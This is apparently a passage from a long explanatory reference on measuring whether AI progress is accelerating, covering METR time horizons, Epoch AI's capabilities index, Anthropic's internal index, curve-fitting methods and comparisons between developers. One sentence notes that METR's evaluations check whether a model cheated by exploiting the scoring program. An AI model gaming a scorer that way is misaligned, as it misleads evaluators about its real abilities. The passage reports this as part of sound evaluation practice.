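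The invented test shows where such a range comes from. Suppose a stronger model solves nearly all the shorter tasks and eight of the ten four-hour tasks. With β still at 1, odds of four to one at four hours imply a horizon of 16 hours, four times the length of the longest task. The horizon would be 36 hours if the model had solved nine of the ten, and a little over nine hours if it had solved seven. If it had solved all ten, the four-hour tasks would set no upper limit on the horizon. Uncertainty about β widens the range further. For the weaker model in the table, by contrast, one more success among the ten one-hour tasks would move the horizon by only about six minutes, because results on both shorter and longer tasks constrain the curve.

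Opus 4.6 was in the same position as the stronger model. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of its original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less. In that position, small analytical choices start to matter. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so it slightly flattened the recent trend. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its test could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

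Longer tasks can help a test keep distinguishing between models as they improve, but they also make new results somewhat less comparable with earlier ones. When METR enlarged its test in January 2026, it acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating (METR, 2026).

Measurement also takes time, which shortens the warning it can provide. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, including time to check whether the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide which to rescore. METR does not evaluate every important release, so a model missing from its chart is not necessarily weak.

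### The harder tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that on the tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is 3.3 doublings a year, compared with 1.7 at the old seven-month pace. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would mean a doubling time of a little over four months, but those two horizons come from different tests, so the difference between that and 3.6 months is weak evidence of a change in pace.

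The team also compared models directly with skilled humans on its coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them. This makes the time horizon harder to extend. A task that no human completes has no human completion time, and long tasks take many hours of human work to time even when people succeed. All the human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total, about as many as sixteen people would need if each worked on the same month-long task.

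METR therefore added tasks that require judgement and can't be scored by a program. In one, models designed new evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was unsurprised by the weak results. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models may be improving on them too, only later. But the 27-hour figure covers only checkable work, and a choice of research direction can rarely be checked within a day.

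### One index from many benchmarks

The ECI needs no human timing. As of June 2026 it combined scores from 41 benchmarks, so that Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even after both have outgrown, or failed to reach, the same tests. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α:

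expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose α is 0.1 for two hypothetical benchmarks, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Under the formula, the second benchmark is 20 points harder than the first, and the model's capability is halfway between the two difficulties. A second model takes only the easier benchmark and scores 88%, while a third takes only the harder one and scores 50%. Both are ten points more capable than the first model, although they have never taken the same test. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, using a Bayesian method that gives a range for each capability as well as a best estimate.

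The formula fixes only the relative distances between models, so Epoch AI has to choose the scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not a third more capable than one at 120. On a benchmark with an α of 0.1, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. Epoch AI also publishes the benchmark scores that a model at each level of the index should get.

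In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Errors in individual scores affect the measured slope most over short periods. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, with a 90% interval of 153.3 to 156.6. Four months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The best estimates imply a slope of 22 points a year. If the two errors are independent, the plausible range is about 11 to 33 points a year, from below the long-run rate to more than double it. The newer model's interval is wider because fewer benchmarks can still separate the strongest models, and its distance from GPT-5's fixed score of 150 probably adds some uncertainty.

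Anthropic built the AECI by adapting Epoch AI's code. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's model card, the index uses about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a score of 161 on the AECI is not equivalent to 161 on the ECI. The private index lets Anthropic add harder tests when public ones saturate and score models it has not released. However, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation or check whether the internal benchmarks favour the skills that Anthropic has recently been training.

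### Whether a point is always worth the same

All of these calculations assume that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability meets this condition. One more degree Celsius is roughly the same amount of extra heat at any temperature, but a person who gets six maths questions right is not 50% better at maths than one who gets four. Lewis accepts that benchmarks mostly rank models correctly, but disputes that they measure how far apart the models are, which we would need to know to say that progress has sped up.

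An apparent speed-up can come from the scale itself, as the five invented models from the start of this reference show. In the steeper case, they scored 100, 105, 110, 120 and 130, and their developer appeared to double its pace. Suppose that each ten-point step above 110 takes no more added ability than each five-point step below it. On a scale corrected for this, the scores are 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, which keep the same ranking but show no speed-up.

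Level thresholds suffer less from this problem than rate thresholds, although any forecast of a crossing date depends on distances.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not take the same amount of research, even though the horizon is measured in a real unit, hours of human work. Going from one hour to two may take more or less research than going from 100 to 200. There is also reason to expect doublings to come faster at the top of the scale. A model that could do any task a human can do, however long, would have an unlimited horizon. If a developer's models improved steadily toward that point, the doubling time would shrink even if the developer's research never got faster.

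Under the ECI's logistic formula, a ten-point gain always multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor, so the distances between scores are not arbitrary if the formula is accepted. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the intervals also come from the model's assumptions, and that seems right. But the assumptions have some empirical support. The highest ECI score rose in a nearly straight line for almost two years while the benchmarks and the leading models changed, which would be a coincidence if the scale stretched unpredictably. A clear departure from that trend would be evidence that something had changed, even if describing progress as "twice as fast" overstated the precision.

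Agreement between scales is also some evidence that progress has sped up. The time horizon's slope is now about 1.9 times its 2019–2025 average, and the ECI's slope rose by a factor of about 2.3 when reasoning models arrived. However, these figures cover different periods, and both measures rely heavily on coding and other checkable tasks, so they could be distorted in the same way. They also agree much more closely on the direction of the change than on its size. This makes it hard to tell whether a red line at exactly double the old pace has been crossed, since the best estimate is 1.9.

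Measuring how long people take to reach the same result avoids the objection, because the comparison does not depend on how results are scaled. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

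The pilot covers a single task and compares two AI models with each other, so it cannot measure the total benefit of AI over working without it. But if METR repeated the pilot with each new generation of models, it could track how much AI helps researchers without having to decide how much a one-point gain in capability helps them.

### From a score to a red line

For Anthropic's acceleration condition, the relevant measure is the ratio of slopes, which METR calculated as 1.9 on the AECI. METR then judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually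 slow. Anthropic's condition also requires someone to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI, which even a perfect ratio would not show. Ajeya Cotra of METR made her own judgement after reading METR's findings alongside Anthropic's policy, and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the line already, as thezvi recounts.

OpenAI's High line concerns how much a model helps researchers, but the company assesses it mainly by testing models on tasks. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that level. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the tests required models to find out why OpenAI's own experiments had failed, write faster code for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, and enter machine-learning competitions. The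 cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High, although it scored very close to Astra on OpenAI's own version of the ECI. A forecaster watching only that index would have had little reason to expect different ratings.

For a line such as "can replace all research staff", the time horizon looks like the more natural guide, since jobs consist of tasks. But someone has to decide which horizon, at which success rate and on which tasks, counts as replacement. The choice of tasks makes a large difference. OpenAI estimated in October that agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, which would put the 50% horizon on those tasks at a few hours instead of 27. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The required length of work matters too. Some people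 would call a model a replacement once it can do a month of work, and others would require a year, a difference of more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months at METR's latest doubling time.

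## How to tell a steeper trend from a single jump

A forecaster can fit a single score well above a developer's past trend exactly with either a jump or a steeper slope, and so can't tell from that score which one occurred. Scores from later models can be used to distinguish the two, but for the first few months the scores expected under each explanation differ by less than the measurement error.

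### Four shapes for a trend

Let y be the score, t the time in years and T the date on which something changes. Four shapes cover most of the debate:

- **Straight line:** y = a + bt
- **Line with a jump:** y = a + bt before T, and y = a + bt + J afterwards
- **Line with a break in slope:** y = a + bt before T, and y = a + bt + c(t − T) afterwards
- **Curve that steepens throughout:** y = a + bt + ct²

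Here a is the starting score, b is the original slope, and J is the size of the jump. In the third shape, the slope rises once, from b to b + c. In the fourth, the slope is b + 2ct, so it rises a little every day, with no single date of change.

Suppose a developer releases models in months 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 that score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. Two more follow, scoring 126 in month 27 and 130 in month 30. The table shows the best fit of each of the first three shapes, with the change placed right after month 24. The typical miss is the root mean square of the differences between the fit and the seven scores.

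| Shape | Final slope (points per year) | Typical miss | Projection for month 33 | Projection for month 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 11.6 | 1.4 | 130.9 | 139.7 |
| Jump of 4.1 points | 10.1 | 0.4 | 131.8 | 139.3 |
| Break in slope | 20.3 | 0.3 | 135.4 | 150.6 |

The jump and the break fit the seven scores about equally well. Their projections for month 33 are less than 4 points apart, which is within the margin of error on one of Anthropic's recent scores (about 4 points in either direction). By month 42, a year after the last model, the projections are 11 points apart, which is more than a year of progress at the old pace. The straight line's projection is near the jump's only because the line spreads the extra gain over the whole period.

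Comparing how well these shapes fit past scores is a poor way to choose among them. A line with a jump or break of size zero is a straight line, so the two more flexible shapes always fit at least as well as the straight line, even if nothing has changed. A fairer test is to fit each shape to only the earlier scores and see which best predicts the later ones.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

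Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), ran this kind of test on four measures of progress. Two were the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks, including its own FrontierMath. The fourth was an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The study compared eight curves:

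| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a possible new slope |
| Line with automatic break | One line, or two with a break at a fitted date | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Steepening that itself slows down |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The slope rises by the same amount each year |
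| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Steepening at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The steepening part grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Since the time-horizon measure is a logarithm, the exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used each curve to predict the later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process until the data ran out. For the other measures, the first cutoff was earlier or later, depending on how much data each curve needed. The researchers recorded errors at several distances into the future and chose in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the following six months. They also tested how fragile each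 ranking was by dropping single models or blocks of a tenth of the data and checking whether a different curve ranked first.

Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models showed both a one-off gain and a slope two to three times steeper than that of other models. A jump and a faster trend can therefore occur together, and a forecaster who assumes it must be one or the other will misread such a case.

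The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions, so Epoch AI suggests that progress there may really not have sped up. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did accelerate lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train on checkable answers.

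Two features of the test limit how far ahead it can guide a forecast. First, the reasoning split uses a label that the other curves lack, and researchers knew by 2026 that the label mattered. A forecaster in late 2024 knew which models were reasoning models but not that they would start a new trend. Second, several continuously steepening curves also predicted well on each measure. They differ little from a steeper straight line over six months but greatly over three years, so Epoch AI declines to name a precise growth rate.

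METR has compared curves too, and found that exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. It rejects an S-curve for now because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

### How the choice of models changes the trend

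Before fitting a curve, an analyst has to decide which models count. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, and its main conclusions held under all of them, but each way can distort a trend:

- **Record-setters** are models that beat every earlier score. A model helped by a lucky measurement is more likely to enter this list, and one that disappoints never does.
- **Named releases** are the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This keeps the disappointing ones, but the companies decide what to number.
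- **Daily maximum** carries the record forward, flat, until a model beats it.
- **Daily interpolation** draws a sloping line from each record to the next.

A change in release schedules can make the daily maximum rise faster even when research does not speed up. Suppose a developer's research steadily gains 10 points a year. If it releases a model once a year, the daily maximum is on average 5 points behind the research. If it switches to quarterly releases, the average gap shrinks to 1.25 points. The switch therefore raises the daily maximum by an average of 3.75 points, although the research is no faster. Epoch AI introduced interpolation to avoid this effect.

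Comparing slopes using only record-setting models can hide a return to the old pace. Anthropic includes only models that advance its frontier. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview and scored below it, so neither could lower the measured speed-up, as Anthropic noted in the Opus 4.8 system card. In July 2026 Anthropic also left out Opus 5, although its point estimate for that model was the highest so far, by a margin far smaller than the error.

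METR's chart had a similar gap. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview but had no results for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the chart showed the apparent jump without one of the models most useful for interpreting it.

### Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

In the Mythos Preview system card of 7 April 2026, Anthropic fitted a line with one break to its best models' AECI scores. It tried three dates for the break, one for each of the three previous models, and divided the slope after the break by the slope before it. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

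*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the release, gives the slopes behind the two ends of that range. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Mythos Preview's score is the same in both cases, but a later break leaves less time for the extra gain, so the final stretch is steeper. With the latest break, the new slope depends entirely on a single model.

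The essay's title comes from multiplying two months by 4.28, which gives 8.6 months of progress at the old pace. But its reading of Anthropic's chart puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, and an 8-point gain took roughly six months at that pace. A slope of 67.4 points a year would have produced about 11 points in two months. The essay suggests that the mismatch may come from an error in reading the chart. It could also arise because a fitted line need not pass through the score at its break. If the line passes below Opus 4.6, it has to rise more than 8 points to reach Mythos Preview.

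Six months is the better-supported figure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also estimates six months of progress in two months, but adds that it becomes six months in three if Mythos Preview needed another month before a full release. Because the interval is so short, that one extra month reduces the apparent speed-up from threefold to twofold.

Anthropic's scores were uncertain, partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy to give a precise score to a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. It repeated the calculation without certain groups of tests and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data then available, to check whether every new model had looked like a break on release. The bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic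 attributed the gain to human research and wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

The jump was also less visible when analysts compared Mythos Preview with the whole industry. According to Todd, outside estimates placed the model roughly on trend on the public ECI. As a reader pointed out under Todd's article, the estimate converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so it was not independent evidence. The two results can still both be true, because a developer that falls behind the industry trend and then catches up shows a jump in its own scores without changing the industry's trend.

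### From a jump in points to a horizon in hours

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also converts the speed-up into a time horizon. It divides a doubling time of three months by 4.28, which gives about 0.7 months. At that rate, the horizon doubles 2.86 times in two months, which would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 87.

METR's measurement did not support a figure that high. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. The final model may have been stronger than the version METR tested, but 87 hours is well above the top of the interval. The bottom of the interval is below Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so this measurement could not establish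 that there had been a jump at all.

The 87-hour figure also depends on the weakest part of the slope calculation. It comes from taking the highest of Anthropic's ratios, assuming that a speed-up in index points produces an equal speed-up in doublings, and compounding the result. Todd instead used the past correlation between the two measures and inferred about 40 hours, which is within METR's interval. Todd also considered a doubling every month, which would have brought the horizon to about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, but called this unlikely and said the jump was probably an outlier.

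Results at an 80% success rate are more informative here because METR has more tasks of the relevant length. Todd named this as a key result to watch, and expected about six hours if Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two. An update posted under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives METR's estimate for the early version as 3 hours 6 minutes, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is 1.4 doublings, or four to six months of progress at the essay's doubling time of three to four months, which is based on METR's chart. The gain is smaller than Todd expected for six months of progress in two, but still fast for a model that METR tested within two months of Opus 4.6's release.

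METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that most reasonable alternatives to METR's statistical model lower the recent 50% time horizons, while many raise the 80% ones. A bend in the trend that appears at only one success rate could therefore come from the choice of statistical model.

### The models that followed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic put Opus 4.7 about 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi concluded that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model, which would mean that the pace of research had not changed.

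Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence against a lasting speed-up than it looks, because it came only nine days after Mythos Preview. Even if Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview internally for some weeks before that, any resulting speed-up in research had almost no time to affect Opus 4.7. Later models provide a better test. Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each new model, so the table compares scores only within the same calculation.

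| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI score | Earlier model, same calculation | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5 | Mythos Preview, 158.3 | On it |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | Mythos Preview, 158.9 | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | Mythos 5, 161.3 | Above |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | Mythos 5, 159.5 | Above, by about as much as other recent Mythos models |

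Anthropic stated the test in June. If the bend at Mythos Preview had been the start of a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have scored even further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview did. Instead, its score fell on a line with the old slope, shifted upward by the size of the jump.

The Mythos 5 score rules out the steepest slope suggested by the spring data, but not the milder one. Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in about two months. The expected gain over that time was 2.6 points at the old slope of 15.5 points a year, 4.8 at a slope of 28.8, and 11.2 at a slope of 67.4. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 ran from 157.3 to 165.4. A gain of 11.2 points would have put its score at 170, far outside that range. A gain of 4.8 would have put it at 163.7, which is inside the range, so the result does not rule out a pace nearly twice the old one.

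Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size. Zvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that it was the first Opus-class model to reach the upper line, and it cost half as much as Mythos 5. A forecaster who follows only Anthropic's best model would see no second jump in July, because Opus 5 barely exceeded Mythos 5, but one who follows the Opus class would see a jump between May and July. If each class keeps making such jumps every few months, the average slope is steeper even though each gain looks like a one-off. Anthropic called the picture inconclusive and did not read Opus 5 as a further change of slope.

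By September, Anthropic was more confident that the jump at Mythos Preview was a one-time event that had raised the whole trend line without permanently increasing the pace. Mythos 5.1 had gained 2.5 points on Mythos 5 in roughly three months, or about 10 points a year, which was no faster than the old slope. But the interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169.0, and the company acknowledged that a very recent speed-up would be hard to detect with its broader indicators of research acceleration. The data fit a jump better than a sharp and lasting acceleration, but did not rule out a moderate acceleration.

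### What later data would separate the two

The distance between new models and the old trend line is the most useful quantity to track, because it stays the same after a single jump but keeps growing if the trend has become steeper. If the old slope is 15.5 points a year and the pace doubles, the distance grows by about 1.3 points a month. If two scores each have a margin of error of 4 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about 5.7 points. It therefore takes more than four months for the effect of a doubling to exceed the margin of error. Distinguishing a doubling from a 1.5-fold increase takes nearly nine months, which matters for a developer whose red line is exactly a doubling. More models in between would shorten the wait, and uncertainty about the old line would lengthen it.

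The comparison should begin after the suspected jump. If a one-year window includes a one-off gain of 5.8 points, a slope of 13.6 points a year rises to 19.4, which looks like a 1.4-fold speed-up. METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic covers a period that includes Mythos Preview, but a jump of this size alone would explain only about half of the increase.

The models also have to be comparable. Comparing successive models of similar size would let us see whether research is moving faster, while a switch to a larger size may produce a jump that the developer cannot repeat every few months. Harder benchmarks would narrow the intervals at the top of the scale. The date a model finished training would be a better guide than its release date, since companies hold some models back for longer than others.

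Todd listed four explanations for Mythos Preview's score, each with different implications for its successors. If the score was a fluke or Anthropic was catching up with rivals, Anthropic's rate of progress should return to normal. An unusually large training run would also give a one-off gain, unless the company could keep increasing computing power at the same rate. If models are acquiring general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, progress on long tasks should keep accelerating, though progress on other benchmarks may stay steady. If AI is making researchers much more productive, progress should accelerate across many kinds of task, and independent measurements of researchers' productivity should rise first. Todd considered the first two explanations the most plausible.

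A continuously steepening curve takes the longest to confirm. A higher slope after the jump could equally come from a one-time change in slope, so a forecaster needs at least two separate stretches of data after the change, with the second clearly steeper than the first. With Anthropic's present margins of error and the slopes in this example, confirming the curve would take most of a year even if the pace doubled from one stretch to the next.

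## How the pace differs between developers

Over the two years to September 2026, the leading AI developers improved at nearly the same pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the second year, their gains ranged from 9 to 22 points, and the developers that gained the most had all started with lower scores.

### Slopes over the same window

Epoch AI has published dated scores for each developer's models as they stood on 1 September 2026. The table shows each developer's highest score as of 1 September in three successive years. The two-year slope is the total gain divided by two. For OpenAI, this is (161.71 − 129.05) ÷ 2, or 16.3 points a year. The one-year slope is the gain since September 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese companies, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

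| Developer | Sept 2024 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Two-year slope | One-year slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 129.05 | 150.00 | 161.71 | 16.3 | 11.7 |
| Anthropic | 130.00 | 144.44 | 162.48 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 127.17 | 145.84 | 157.12 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| xAI | – | 146.91 | 156.15 | – | 9.2 |
| Meta | 128.97 | 133.03 | 155.16 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| Alibaba | 125.34 | 144.77 | 156.42 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
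| DeepSeek | 124.59 | 141.97 | 155.18 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| Moonshot | – | 140.58 | 157.33 | – | 16.8 |

The two-year slopes are sensitive to the start date. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, which raised its best score from 129.05 to 136.64 in a day. Moving the start of the window from 1 September to 30 September lowers OpenAI's slope to 13.1 points a year and raises Anthropic's to 16.9.

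A least-squares line depends less on the two end points. We can fit one for each developer, using the models since 12 September 2024 that beat all of that developer's earlier models. The slope is about 14 points a year for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 15 for Anthropic, and 13 for all Chinese developers treated as one. At these rates, Anthropic would need about three years to gain 4 points on OpenAI, which is roughly the margin of error on a single score.

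The one-year slopes differ much more. The four developers with the highest scores in September 2025 (OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba) gained 9 to 12 points over the next year. The four with the lowest scores gained 13 to 22. Meta, which had started 17 points behind OpenAI, gained the most.

Anthropic also started behind OpenAI, by 5.6 points, and finished 0.8 points ahead. It gained 6.3 points more than OpenAI over the year, and nearly 90% of that difference came from closing the initial gap. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave Anthropic its first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A developer that is catching up can improve much faster than it did before without AI doing any of its research, which is one reason a high slope alone doesn't show that a rate threshold is near.

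### How the autumn releases changed the slopes

OpenAI's slope over the past year depends heavily on which models it is measured between. From GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) to GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7, April 2026), OpenAI gained 11.7 points in 259 days, or about 16.5 points a year. The table shows only 11.7 points for the year because OpenAI released nothing better in the four months after GPT-5.5 Pro. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the table ends. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's score for Astra was 169 in October. The slope from GPT-5 to Astra is 17.7 points a year.

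Even that figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results arrive. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reported Astra's original score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. With that score, the slope from GPT-5 is 14.9, close to the long-run frontier trend of 14.

Anthropic's latest gain is larger. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, 11.5 points above Fable 5 five months earlier, which implies about 27 points a year. But this slope comes from only two models, and the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone means it could be from about 20 to 35 points a year.

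Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that Fable 5.2 was above the trend for reasoning models but called its score "just one data point". Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June and then extended, predicted a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that interval.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and Hong names it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the index. If only Anthropic had sped up, we would expect OpenAI to fall behind. OpenAI's quick return to the top suggests that both companies were moving faster than the old trend, or that both had released the results of many months' work at about the same time.

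### Who leads, and by how many months

The lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A developer's distance from the trend is more stable than its rank.

That distance can be expressed in months. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, on 16 July 2026. The frontier trend line had passed that score around 10 February, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind it. The table shows this lag for a recent model from each developer.

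| Model | Developer | First release in 2026 | ECI score | Position relative to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 174 | 5 months ahead |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | 169 | 3 months ahead |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 30 September | 166 | On it |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 157.3 | 5 months behind |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2 August | 156.4 | 6 months behind |
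| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 12 August | 156.2 | 7 months behind |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 5 August | 155.2 | 8 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (updated version) | DeepSeek | 13 August | 155.2 | 8 months behind |

The developers in the table fall into two groups. The three largest American developers are a few months apart, and everyone else is about half a year or more behind the leaders. The second group includes both American and Chinese developers, so nationality alone does not explain the gap. The first three scores in the table come from later versions of the index than the others, so differences of a month or two mean little. Several of the developers have since released newer models.

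Release dates affect estimates of a lag, because developers improve continuously but release models in steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, measures the lag in three ways: from the next frontier model above the lagging model's score, from the next one below it, and from a fitted line. For Kimi K3, these methods give lags of 4.4, 5.3 and 5.1 months. scaling01 prefers the fitted line because it doesn't depend on the date of any single release.

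### The gap between the United States and China

Estimates of the US–China gap vary more than these methods do. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. It reports that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, however, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the lag looks much longer when converted from points than when counted directly in months.

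In October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate index of cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the general US–China gap at six to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This figure measures how similarly the models perform on the chosen test, not how soon the weaker model will reach the stronger one's present level. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of several months if scores rise by only a few per cent in that time.

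The gap also changes abruptly with each release. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was 8.9 points behind the best American one. Kimi K3 cut the gap to 5.2 points the next day. The gap had been 4.7 points on 1 September 2024 and 5.2 a year later, so Chinese developers have roughly kept pace with the frontier over two years without clearly narrowing the gap.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) put the lag at around eight months in the spring, arguing that Chinese models perform worse in practice than on benchmarks. It also suggests that Chinese developers rely on American models, for example to generate training data, so a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic might slow them too. If so, their trend partly reflects earlier American progress and reveals little about how fast they would progress alone.

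### Time horizons

Time horizons rank the developers differently from the ECI. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150.0 on the ECI, a score Anthropic reached three and a half months after OpenAI. But METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than twice GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. The frontier time horizon usually doubles in about three and a half months, so Anthropic's lag on the ECI does not appear in the time horizons.

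METR's estimated time horizon for Anthropic's models rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 3.6 doublings in a little over 11 months, or one every 3.2 months. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that the doubling time could be anywhere from under two months to nearly five.

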